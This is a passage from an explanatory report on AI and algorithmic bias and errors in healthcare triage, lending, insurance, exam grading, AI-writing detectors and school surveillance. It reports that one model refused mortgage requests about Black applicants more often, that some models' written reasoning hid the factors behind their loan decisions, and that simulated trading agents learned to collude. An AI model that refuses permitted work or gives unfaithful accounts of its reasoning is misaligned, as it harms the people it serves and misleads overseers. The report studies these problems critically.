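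Labelling a patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ made the models recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment more often. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they suggested mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as doctors considered appropriate. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes, and basic tests or no tests more often for those with lower incomes.

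The models therefore recommended unnecessary procedures for some patients and too few tests for others. Some differences might be defensible, since a homeless patient may have nowhere safe to recover. Income is harder to defend as a reason to scan one patient and not another with identical symptoms. The audit tested models that are now old, and it measured their recommendations rather than what happened to patients whose doctors used them.

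Another audit found no such bias in pain treatment. In *Racial, ethnic, and sex bias in large language model opioid recommendations for pain management*, Young, Enichen and colleagues (2025) made 480 versions of 40 real cases by varying the patient's race and sex. Neither characteristic affected the recommendations of GPT-4 or Google's Gemini. This suggests that not every model repeats the undertreatment of Black patients' pain that earlier research found among doctors. But 40 cases can miss small differences, and the audit did not vary housing or sexuality, where Omar and colleagues found some of the largest effects.

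### An alarm that missed most sepsis

Older hospital software shows why a developer's own accuracy figures are not enough. Epic, whose records system many US hospitals use, supplied a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had published a thorough test.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. At the threshold examined, the model caught 843 of these cases and missed the other 67%. It raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, and 88% of those alarms were false.

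The researchers also measured how often the model gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it. Random scoring would achieve 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the figure in Michigan was 63%. Doctors had also spotted many of the cases the model caught. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated promptly with antibiotics, or 7% of all the sepsis cases.

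Epic later revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients.

### Chatbots that people consult at home

Clinicians could catch the AI's mistakes in Kenya's clinics and in the first phase of Utah's pilot, but no one checks a public chatbot's answer before the user acts on it. The user must also decide which symptoms to mention.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

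| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

The people who used chatbots did no better than the control group. Some left out important details, and others failed to pick the right suggestion from a list that included wrong ones. The models, including GPT-4o, are no longer current, and a newer chatbot might ask better questions.

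OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for such users in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested it on 60 clinician-written cases, each under 16 different test conditions. In 52% of its answers on emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. It recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions. But it told some patients who had diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) or whose breathing was failing to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

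The product's advice on borderline cases also shifted when a friend or relative in the case played down the symptoms. The odds of a change were 11.7 times as high (confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), and most changes were towards less urgent care. Its crisis message for people with suicidal thoughts appeared less reliably when the person described a method, although a specific method usually signals greater danger.

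The patient's race and gender had no significant effect on the advice, unlike in the audit by Omar and colleagues, but the test was too small to rule out differences that would matter to patients. The 52% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health gets real emergencies wrong, because the researchers chose the cases to probe its limits, and its answers to 16 versions of one case are not independent tests. Still, although it handled strokes well, its errors with failing breathing are serious enough to need urgent correction.

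## What has gone wrong in finance?

Banks and insurers often let software act alone, so a mistake can reach a customer before any employee knows about it. The documented harm to borrowers comes mostly from scoring models and fixed rules. The evidence on language models comes mainly from experiments, and much of the evidence on markets comes from simulations.

### Identical mortgage applications

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) audited mortgage decisions by OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*. They made six versions of each of 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022, one for each combination of race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). They then asked the model whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

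The model recommended approval for Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than for white applicants, and the interest rates it suggested for Black applicants were 0.35 percentage points higher. A white applicant's credit score would have to fall by about 120 points to reduce the chance of approval as much. The gaps were wider for weaker applications. With a credit score of 654, a Black applicant would pay about $35,700 more interest over 30 years on a loan of average size.

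All eight models in the study, from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants. The approval gaps varied, and Meta's models approved nearly everyone. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus answered almost every request about a white applicant but only 74% of those about a Black applicant, often refusing on the grounds that race should play no part. These refusals could have delayed Black customers' applications at a bank that used the model.

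The higher rates had no obvious business justification. In a separate sample of 1,000 real loans, Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments about equally often.

Lenders would not normally tell a model the applicant's race, so Bowen and colleagues also tried weaker signals. They tested two instructions against bias as well:

| What the model received | Approval gap (percentage points) | Interest rate gap (percentage points) |
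|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 8.5 | 0.35 |
| Stated race, and an instruction to "use no bias" | None detected | 0.14 |
| Stated race, and an instruction to obey fair-lending law | About 2.6 | About 0.25 |
| A typically Black or white name | 1.3 | 0.10 |
| A city with many or few Black residents | None detected | 0.06 |

The plain instruction, "use no bias", worked better than the legal one, but neither removed the gap in interest rates. A lender that checked only approvals would have concluded that the plain instruction had solved the problem.

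### Later audits

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson et al., 2026) tested four small open models on 8,373 loan applications that US lenders had refused, all from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. The models also assessed a copy of each application that had the details of a mostly White area with a similar income in the same metropolitan region. Three of the four models refused the originals more often than the copies. The gap was widest for Hispanic areas in New York, where Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the copies. Instructions to avoid bias did not reliably narrow the gap, and some widened it.

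The prompts in this audit stated the share of minority residents, which a careful lender would leave out. The audit also found that the fourth model, from the French company Mistral, refused both versions about equally often but gave more reasons for refusing the one from the minority area. Approval rates would not reveal this difference, yet an applicant who wants to reapply has to address every reason given.

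Some newer models are biased in the opposite direction. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2,500 invented loan applications for influences that the models did not mention in their written reasoning. Five models favoured women, by roughly two percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from ethnic minorities 6 percentage points more often than otherwise similar applicants. When two applications differed only in a sentence about religion, it treated the same level of debt as decisive in one and acceptable in the other. Neither explanation cited religion, so a loan officer reading them would have found nothing wrong.

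A model that passes an audit can also become biased later. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 on 1,500 pairs of applications with typically Black and White names. The paper is a preliminary draft by two Bank of England staff and does not represent the Bank's views. Gemma 3 treated the two groups alike, but its internal activity still distinguished them, and artificially strengthening that signal reversed many decisions. A small amount of further training made the model consistently biased. A bank that customises a model should therefore repeat the audit afterwards.

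None of these loan audits covers the leading models of late 2026. Together they show that the size and even the direction of the bias depend on the model and the prompt, so a lender has to test the system it uses.

### Real lenders

For the most common type of home-purchase loan, US lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic White applicants in 2023, according to Agarwal and colleagues. Differences in credit scores, debts and other risks explain most of this gap. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* puts the unexplained part at one to two percentage points, and attributes some of that to risks missing from the data. GPT-4 Turbo's gap of 8.5 points was several times larger than this unexplained part, but the model was told applicants' race, and a bank that did this would be misusing it.

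Older lending software may have narrowed some racial gaps. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* links automated underwriting to smaller gaps in who gets a loan, but slightly larger gaps in what borrowers pay.

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined a US online lender's records of 79,251 personal loans that software had approved and priced without human involvement. If a lender judges risk correctly, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable. Instead, loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, which suggests that women paid too much for the risk they posed. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, less than loans to any other racial group in the study, so the lender had probably undercharged them.

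The lender's model used neither race nor sex. Adding both would have corrected the errors, but US fair-lending law forbids it. The researchers had to infer borrowers' race and sex from personal details such as names. The profit figures cover only people who received loans, so the researchers could not tell from them whether the software wrongly refused anyone.

### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations about its lending, including its use of AI. The software consisted of scoring models and fixed rules. ABA Banking Journal's *AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) describes a three-stage process in which "knockout rules" could reject an applicant early.

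In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that the lender, Earnest, used a model that considered the average default rate at an applicant's college. The model could therefore penalise a reliable borrower because former students had defaulted. The office alleged that this hurt Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. It also alleged that Earnest had a rule that automatically refused some people because of their immigration status, trained models on arbitrary decisions by its own staff, did not test them for unequal effects, and sent refused applicants inaccurate notices.

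Earnest agreed to stop using the college default rate and the immigration rule, to write policies for the responsible use of AI, and to report regularly to the state. No court ruled on the allegations, but the case shows how a regulator can find discrimination in the choice of a single input without explaining the whole model.

### Insurance claims and prices

In the best-known US case about insurance claims outside health, Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner, is suing State Farm, alleging that software that screens claims for possible fraud gave Black customers more paperwork and longer delays. Her complaint, *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* (2022), relies on a survey of about 800 Black and white policyholders. State Farm denies discriminating.

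In September 2023 the judge dismissed part of the case but let a claim under the Fair Housing Act continue. Bloomberg Government's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023) reported that she found the plaintiffs had plausibly connected the racial differences to the company's practices. She ruled only that the claim deserved a hearing. The survey can show that Black customers waited longer, but not that an algorithm was responsible.

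Court records in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* show how little outsiders know about State Farm's alleged screening tools. In February 2024 a magistrate judge noted that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether the tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure" either. Two years later the parties were still exchanging evidence. *State Farm hit with lawsuit as policyholders claim AI-driven discrimination* (Romero, 2025) describes a second lawsuit, which makes similar allegations on behalf of an elderly, disabled couple in Alabama.

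Language models may cause different problems in claims handling. *Beyond the Binary Gender Bias in LLM Evaluated Insurance Claims* (2026) tested six models and found no significant difference between men and women when the models had full information. But GPT-4o awarded $128 to $288 more to claimants who had not specified a gender when the claims included their names. When the researchers removed the names, it favoured non-binary claimants. Three of the models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet, showed no gender gaps.

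Pricing by location can discriminate against minorities. In 2017 ProPublica compared car insurance premiums with accident costs in four US states and found that some insurers charged minority neighbourhoods up to 30% more than other areas with similar costs. The industry disputed the method. The analysis covered conventional pricing formulas, but a more capable model trained on the same prices could learn the same pattern.

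State regulators have begun to examine insurers' AI. Bailey reports in *Insurance AI Under Fire for Alleged Racial Bias* that 12 states are testing a standard set of questions about it.

### Fraud alerts and frozen accounts

Fraud is rare, so even an accurate detector flags mostly honest customers, as in the earlier essay example. Suppose 500 of a bank's one million card payments are fraudulent. A system that catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 0.5% of honest payments would stop 400 fraudulent payments and about 5,000 honest ones, so only about 7% of its alerts would be correct.

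This may be a reasonable trade for a card payment, because the customer can often confirm it by text message within a minute. Suspected money laundering is much harder to clear up. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, surveyed 19 of them for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). They had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and sent the authorities about 640,000 reports, so roughly 96% of alerts led to no report. At the typical bank, the authorities followed up about 4% of the reports. Some of the rest may have concerned real criminals whom nobody had time to pursue, so a bank seldom learns whether its suspicion was right. A model trained on the bank's old reports will learn to predict whom the staff suspected rather than who laundered money.

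Customers can lose access to their money while a bank waits for permission to process a suspicious payment. In the UK, a bank that asks the National Crime Agency for consent must hold the payment for up to seven working days, and for another 31 days if the agency refuses. A frozen current account can cause a customer to miss rent or a small firm to miss payroll. Telling the customer about the report can be a crime, because it might warn a launderer, so staff may be unable to explain the delay. Since April 2026, UK banks have had to give 90 days' notice and a reason before closing a newly opened account, with exceptions for suspected crime.

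Language models could reduce false alarms by reading the invoice behind an unusual payment, but they could also flag payments because of the sender's name. *MortarBench* (2026) tested mortgage agents by inserting deposits into bank statements and asking which of them could have come from abroad. Models from four developers, including Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, picked out deposits from people with Arabic, Hindi or Chinese names in all 120 cases. Across all seven models tested, the rate for English names was 15.7%. Asking which deposits "could" have come from abroad invites guesses, but the models guessed far more readily for some names than others. If a bank used the answers to choose which accounts to investigate, customers with Arabic, Hindi or Chinese names would have to explain ordinary transfers from relatives in the same town.

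### Similar models, similar trades

In trading, a decision that is sensible for one firm can be dangerous when many firms make it together. Suppose that 100 funds each buy or sell $10 million of shares. If they decide independently, most orders cancel out. With *N* funds trading an amount *s* each, and a correlation of *ρ* between any two funds' decisions, the typical net order is:

*s* × √(*N* × (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*))

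Suppose 100 funds each make a trade whose size has a standard deviation of $10 million. If the trades are uncorrelated, their total has a standard deviation of $100 million. If each pair of trades has a correlation of 0.5, that rises to about $710 million, although no fund has increased its own trade. Trades become more correlated when funds buy the same model, train on the same data or react to the same news. If the funds all have to sell, falling prices can trigger further sales.

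Automated and crowded trading has already disrupted markets. In August 2007, several hedge funds with similar computer-driven strategies lost heavily within days, probably because one large fund sold its holdings and pushed down the prices of shares that the others held. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a large automated sale helped to send US share prices down sharply, and they recovered most of the loss within minutes. Both events predate language models, so they show that such trading can contribute to sudden losses, but not how much today's AI adds to the risk.

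The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned of two scenarios, rather than reporting actual events, in *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (2025). Widespread use of AI could lead firms to take similar positions and behave alike under stress. A trading system might also learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely.

Some experimental evidence goes against the fear of herding. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee of the US Federal Reserve tested language models in a trading experiment that earlier researchers had run with finance professionals. Each trader received a private clue about an asset's value and saw what other traders had done. The models relied more on their own clues and copied other traders less than the professionals did, which suggests that AI advice could reduce panics driven by imitation.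 But each trader in the experiment had a separate clue, whereas real funds that ask the same model about the same headline could all sell at once without copying each other.

### Agents that learn not to compete

Pricing software can also keep prices high without being instructed to. Suppose two dealers each earn four cents a share and split a market of 10,000 shares a day, making $200 each. If one cuts its margin to three cents, it wins all the business and makes $300 that day. The next day its rival matches the cut, and both make $150. After four days at the lower margin, the first dealer has made $750, compared with $800 if it had kept its margin at four cents. Software that learns from many such rounds can end up keeping its margin high because undercutting earns less.

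*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes simulated sellers that learned by trial and error, could not communicate, and settled on prices above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) reports a similar result in a simulated financial market. Some of the trading agents earned excessive profits by learning to punish rivals that traded too aggressively. Others earned them because, after a few bad results, they had all wrongly learned to avoid aggressive trading. In both cases other investors lost money, and prices became less informative about what the asset was worth.

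Simulated agents can practise against each other at length in a stable market, whereas real traders face new competitors and changing conditions. The best evidence from an actual market comes from petrol stations. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software and found that profit margins rose where stations had competitors. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted it. No one yet knows whether trading firms' agents do the same. Regulators would find it hard to prosecute if they did, because cartel law generally requires an agreement.

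### Are the existing rules enough?

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has said it does not plan extra rules for AI. It relies on the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers, and on a regime that holds named senior managers responsible. Such rules apply whatever software a firm uses, so they do not go out of date when the technology changes. Massachusetts likewise acted against Earnest without needing an AI law. Exchanges can already halt a market that is falling too fast, and many regulators require trading firms to test their algorithms and be able to switch them off.

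The House of Commons Treasury Committee disagreed in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026). It criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach that risked serious harm to consumers and the financial system. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and asked the FCA and the Bank to run AI-specific stress tests.

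The case for existing rules is strongest where one firm harms its own customers and a regulator can inspect the software. It is weaker for markets, because every firm can obey the rules while their combined trades cause a crash. Patel, in *It's still not magic*, makes a similar point about firms' shared dependence on a few AI suppliers. Supervisors also lack basic information. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks and regulators from the major economies, reported in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring AI use in finance.

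The Bank of England could stress-test trading firms by having each one run its systems on the same invented shock, such as a false report of a bank failure, without placing real orders. The Bank could then add up the orders the systems tried to place to see whether they would all sell at once, which no firm can find out by testing only its own systems.

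## What has gone wrong in education?

Schools and exam boards seldom let software decide alone, but its errors have put university places at risk, delayed degrees and brought armed police to a school. Teachers, pupils or journalists often noticed the errors, but the companies that made the software seldom did.

### The 2020 A-level algorithm

A-levels are the exams that pupils in England take at about 18, and universities offer places on condition that pupils get particular grades. When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, the government cancelled the exams. The regulator, Ofqual, asked schools for the grade they expected each pupil to get and for a ranking of the pupils in each subject. According to its *Grading gaps in summer 2020*, Ofqual did not simply award the teachers' grades, because it wanted to avoid grade inflation and hold all schools to one standard.

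The exam company Pearson set out the procedure in *The Direct Centre-level Performance approach* (2020):

1. Work out what share of the school's pupils got each grade in the subject from 2017 to 2019.
2. Adjust those shares if the 2020 pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors.
3. Lay the teachers' ranking over the adjusted shares.
4. Read off each pupil's grade.

Suppose a class has 20 pupils, and the school's adjusted record allows two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds. If the teacher believes that five pupils deserve an A, those ranked third, fourth and fifth still get a B, regardless of what they wrote or could have written.

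On results day, 13 August, about 39% of grades in England were lower than teachers had proposed. The education magazine Tes pointed out that the method was unfair to pupils at recently improved schools, because the schools' old results still set the benchmark. Tes added that a strong pupil at a weak school would not necessarily lose out, since the model considered pupils' earlier exam results. But those results entered at the second step, where one excellent pupil in a class of 20 could only slightly change the class's grades.

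Private schools did comparatively well. Ofqual let teachers' grades stand for very small classes because the statistics were unreliable for them. Private schools have more small classes. Their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.0 points at comprehensive schools.

A message among the government emails in Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021) had warned officials in advance that judging pupils on their schools' past results risked inequality being "baked into the system". After days of protest, the government gave every pupil the higher of the two grades, a decision that Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) dates to 17 August. By then some popular courses were full, and some pupils had to wait a year. In *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020), Ofqual concluded that an appeal process had been essential for pupils whom the model fitted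 badly.

The algorithm was a statistical formula that was not trained on pupils' work. Its main fault was that it graded pupils on what others had done. Software that assesses a pupil's own essay avoids this fault, but it can misinterpret the essay.

### Wrong scores in Massachusetts

In 2025 an AI system wrongly scored about 1,400 of the 750,000 essays in the Massachusetts state tests, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). A teacher in Lowell noticed odd results in mid-July. When a school official re-marked three of the essays, two were off by one or two points, and the third rose from zero to six out of seven.

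The state blamed a temporary technical problem and said it affected one or two pupils in each of 145 districts. Its contractor, Cognia, rescored the essays, rechecked random batches and had resolved the matter by early August. The scores were still preliminary, teachers checked them, and the state gives districts time each year to query them, so the pupils probably suffered little lasting harm.

The error rate was only 0.2%, and checking a small random sample would have missed nearly all of the wrong scores. In at least one other state, New Jersey, software alone scored about 90% of essays in last year's state tests, according to ClassCloud, an education technology company's newsletter.

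Human markers also make mistakes. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Google's gemini-3.8-flash agreed with human markers on 85% to 92% of pass/fail decisions. Nearly all the disagreements concerned scripts within 1.5 points of the pass mark. In several of the few large discrepancies, the AI was right and the human marker had made a clerical error. The model could therefore be useful as a second marker. If it were the only marker, 8 to 15 of every 100 candidates would get a different pass/fail result from the one a human would give.

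### Lower marks for weaker English

A language model can also undervalue a correct answer because of how the pupil writes. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote answers to 60 questions in essay writing, maths and programming. They then rewrote each answer in three styles while trying to keep the content the same. Two open models marked them out of ten, with instructions to ignore grammar and informal language. On essays, they still took off marks:

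| Change to the essay | Points lost, Meta's Llama 3.3 | Points lost, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

The same changes made little difference in maths and programming, where an answer is easier to check. The test used old models and only 20 essays, which the researchers wrote themselves. Slang can also make an argument less clear as well as changing its style.

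*AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (Feser and Tschisgale, 2026) tested eleven automated scoring methods, including two OpenAI models, on real answers from 116 pupils in Hamburg. The pupils had to explain why an astronaut in space cannot hear a colleague shout but can hear him faintly when their helmets touch. An expert scored the physics and the language separately. All eleven methods were more likely to underrate the physics when the language was weaker. Each point lost on a five-step language scale raised the odds of underrating by a factor of 1.3 to 3.9, although the link was not statistically significant for every method. Earlier research has found a similar bias among physics teachers, so a school that switched to AI marking might only be replacing one biased marker with another.

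A pupil's first language may itself affect how accurately AI scores their essays. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which GPT-4o scored essays by American pupils and, in a separate session, guessed each writer's first language. On some topics, its scoring errors for non-native speakers were larger when it had guessed their first language correctly. The paper also cites an earlier test of GPT-4 that found no significant bias by sex or first language.

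Even a consistent gap in scores can be hard to interpret. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) describes an open model that scored essays from an English-language test. Its scores were off by a steady amount that depended on the writer's first language, and the experiment could not show whether this was bias or a real difference in proficiency. An exam board could correct a steady bias by adjusting the scores, but if the difference were real, the adjustment would introduce an error.

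There is less evidence about race. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) cites research by the testing organisation ETS in which ChatGPT scored Asian American pupils 1.1 points lower than human markers did on a six-point scale, and white, Black and Hispanic pupils 0.9 points lower. The extra penalty for Asian American pupils was therefore 0.2 points. In a demonstration in *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), ChatGPT gave an essay a higher score when the prompt called the pupil "White" than when it said "Black", but a single essay cannot show how often this happens.

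### Different feedback and advice

Models also give different feedback on the same essay depending on how the pupil is described. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, asked four older models for feedback on 600 essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds, changing only the description of the writer. Essays attributed to Black pupils got more praise and more comments about personal experience. Essays attributed to Hispanic pupils got more corrections to their English, much as essays attributed to pupils still learning the language did. Essays attributed to white pupils got more advice on evidence and argument, which is what improves a persuasive essay. Names typical of a racial group, given without stating the pupil's race, had smaller and less consistent effects.

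Family income had the largest effect in a counterfactual audit of school counselling advice from language models. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) is based on 243,000 answers from six models, including GPT-5.2. When given no other information about a pupil, the models rated a "low-income" pupil's prospects after leaving school 0.59 points lower on a four-point scale than an unlabelled pupil's, and an "affluent" pupil's 0.39 points higher.

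Some of the bias ran against the usual stereotypes. For example, the models recommended more ambitious college plans for Black girls than for unlabelled pupils. Across the groups, the average bias fell from 0.19 points with vague descriptions to 0.07 when the prompt gave concrete facts such as grades and attendance. A school that uses such a tool should therefore supply the pupil's record and leave out the family's income unless it is relevant to the question, as it would be for a bursary.

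University advice from AI models can also follow gender stereotypes. The models in *Where Should I Study?* (2025) steered women towards social sciences and men towards engineering and computer science. None of these experiments tracked whether real pupils took the advice, so the harm to their education has not been measured.

### What exam regulators allow

England's rules do not allow AI to be the only marker of a pupil's work, as Ofqual's *Principles of AI use in marking* restates. This is partly because Ofqual describes an assessor as "a person" who makes judgements, according to Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*. Exam boards can still use AI to support or check human markers.

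Pupils can now challenge a mark and ask for a second human review. Ofqual's chief, Sir Ian Bauckham, has also objected that such appeals would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the main marker, Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reports. The assessment industry body eAA replies that human markers tire and drift from the standard, and that a system can refer answers to a person when its confidence is low. This works if the system's confidence predicts its mistakes well, which an exam board can test before using the system. The United States has no equivalent national rule, and each state decides how to score its own tests.

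### Accusations based on AI detectors

According to Tes' *Ofqual* (2026), pupils in England can lose an entire GCSE or A-level for undisclosed use of AI in coursework. A false accusation can therefore be as serious as a wrong grade. Many universities check for undisclosed use with detectors, which estimate how much of a text an AI wrote.

Turnitin, which sells the best-known AI detector to universities, says its false-positive rate is below 1% for documents it rates as more than 20% AI-written. Vanderbilt University switched the tool off in August 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before, so even a 1% rate could have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers.

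Non-native English speakers are at particular risk of having their writing mistaken for AI's. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 human-written essays from an English-language test. On average, the detectors wrongly classified 61% of them as AI-written, but they made very few such mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Many detectors look for predictable wording, and people with a smaller vocabulary tend to write more predictably. Turnitin's tool was not among the seven, and some detectors have since improved. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that one commercial detector, Pangram, had error rates close to zero.

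Australian Catholic University shows what can happen when staff trust a weaker tool. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) describes internal documents, according to which the university recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called these figures "substantially overstated" but did not give its own total. It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, which would be about 1,500 cases if the total of 6,000 is right. A dismissal does not prove that a student was innocent, and the number of innocent students the university found guilty is unknown.

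Madeleine, a final-year nursing student, waited six months for the university to clear her. Her transcript read "results withheld" during that time, and she believes this was one reason she didn't get a graduate job. A paramedic student supplied dozens of pages of evidence against a report that labelled 84% of his essay as AI-written. When he asked for the university's other evidence, he received his own essay without the highlighting. Staff also asked students for their internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended.

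The university had warned its staff about false positives in May 2023, in *Turnitin AI detection false positive risks*. Its later guidance, *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, told them not to refer a student based only on the detector's report. The university says it dismissed any such case immediately, but emails and documents obtained by Bergin's outlet, the Australian broadcaster ABC, indicate that it regularly relied on the report alone. It dropped the tool in March 2025, after knowing of problems for more than a year, and said it regretted the effect of slow investigations on some students.

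The University of Melbourne still uses Turnitin's AI writing detector. In *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool*, the university argues that much of the criticism concerns poor free tools and that a high score does not automatically lead to an allegation. But its student union, UMSU, describes a hearing at which a student was told that the panel knew how unreliable the technology was. The panel dropped the allegation a week later.

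Markers can still suspect students of using AI after the detector is switched off. The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* reports that some markers downgraded genuine work for being "too perfect". It also reminds staff that the university must prove misconduct. Watching a student write, or asking them to explain the essay in person, gives better evidence than a detector's percentage score, but takes more of a lecturer's time.

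### Dropout scores in Wisconsin

For more than a decade, Wisconsin has scored pupils on their risk of dropping out. Its Dropout Early Warning System uses data such as test results, attendance and discipline to estimate whether a pupil will graduate on time, so that schools can offer help early.

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that the scores rank pupils' risk fairly well. The system may have raised graduation rates by a few percent, but the data are also consistent with no benefit. Much of the risk depended on the school and district, so helping every pupil in the worst-affected schools could target support about as efficiently as scoring each pupil.

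In 2023 the news organisation The Markup published the results of a state's internal review of a system that predicts whether pupils will graduate on time. Nearly three-quarters of its predictions that a pupil would not graduate on time were wrong, and the share of these predictions that were wrong was 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils than for white ones. Such an error does no harm if it brings a pupil tutoring, but a teacher who sees a "high risk" label may also expect less of that pupil. The state's education department denied that the analysis was racist and said that it reflected inequality in the school system.

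### Software that reads pupils' messages

Thousands of American schools use software to scan what pupils write on school accounts for signs of violence or self-harm. In August 2025 the Associated Press examined alerts from one such program, Gaggle, in Lawrence, Kansas. Gaggle had flagged about 1,200 incidents over ten months, and school officials had judged almost two-thirds of them to be of no concern. More than 200 of these false alarms came from homework.

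In an online chat, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee made an offensive joke about killing people after classmates had teased her about her tan. The school's monitoring software, Gaggle, flagged it. Police arrested and strip-searched her, and she spent a night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said that the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as a "teachable moment". The message was real and contained threatening words, so a more accurate detector might also have flagged it, but the school and the police decided how to respond.

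Some educators told the Associated Press that the alerts had saved lives. That is plausible, because a pupil may write about suicide without telling any adult, but independent research has not shown that such software lowers suicide rates. Scanning also creates a store of pupils' private writing. In Vancouver, Washington, a school district accidentally gave reporters almost 3,500 unredacted pupil documents in response to a records request.

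### A snack packet and armed police

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen was eating crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Software from the company Omnilert, which searches the school's camera footage for guns, flagged what he was holding. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence:

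| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | District safety staff and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Officers pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him, he told The Baltimore Banner. They found the empty packet.

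*What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Omnilert's own staff had also looked at the image and passed it on. The district's reviewers cancelled the alert within two minutes, but the principal did not know they had. Maryland's inspector general for education found that anyone who zoomed in on the image on a phone could easily miss the cancellation message. The district had sent the alert to 15 people, most of whom had no part in deciding whether it was real.

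Omnilert and the district said at first that the system had worked as intended. The district later retrained staff and police and accepted the inspector general's recommendations. The Baltimore Banner reports that Allen is in therapy and avoids the benches where the police found him.

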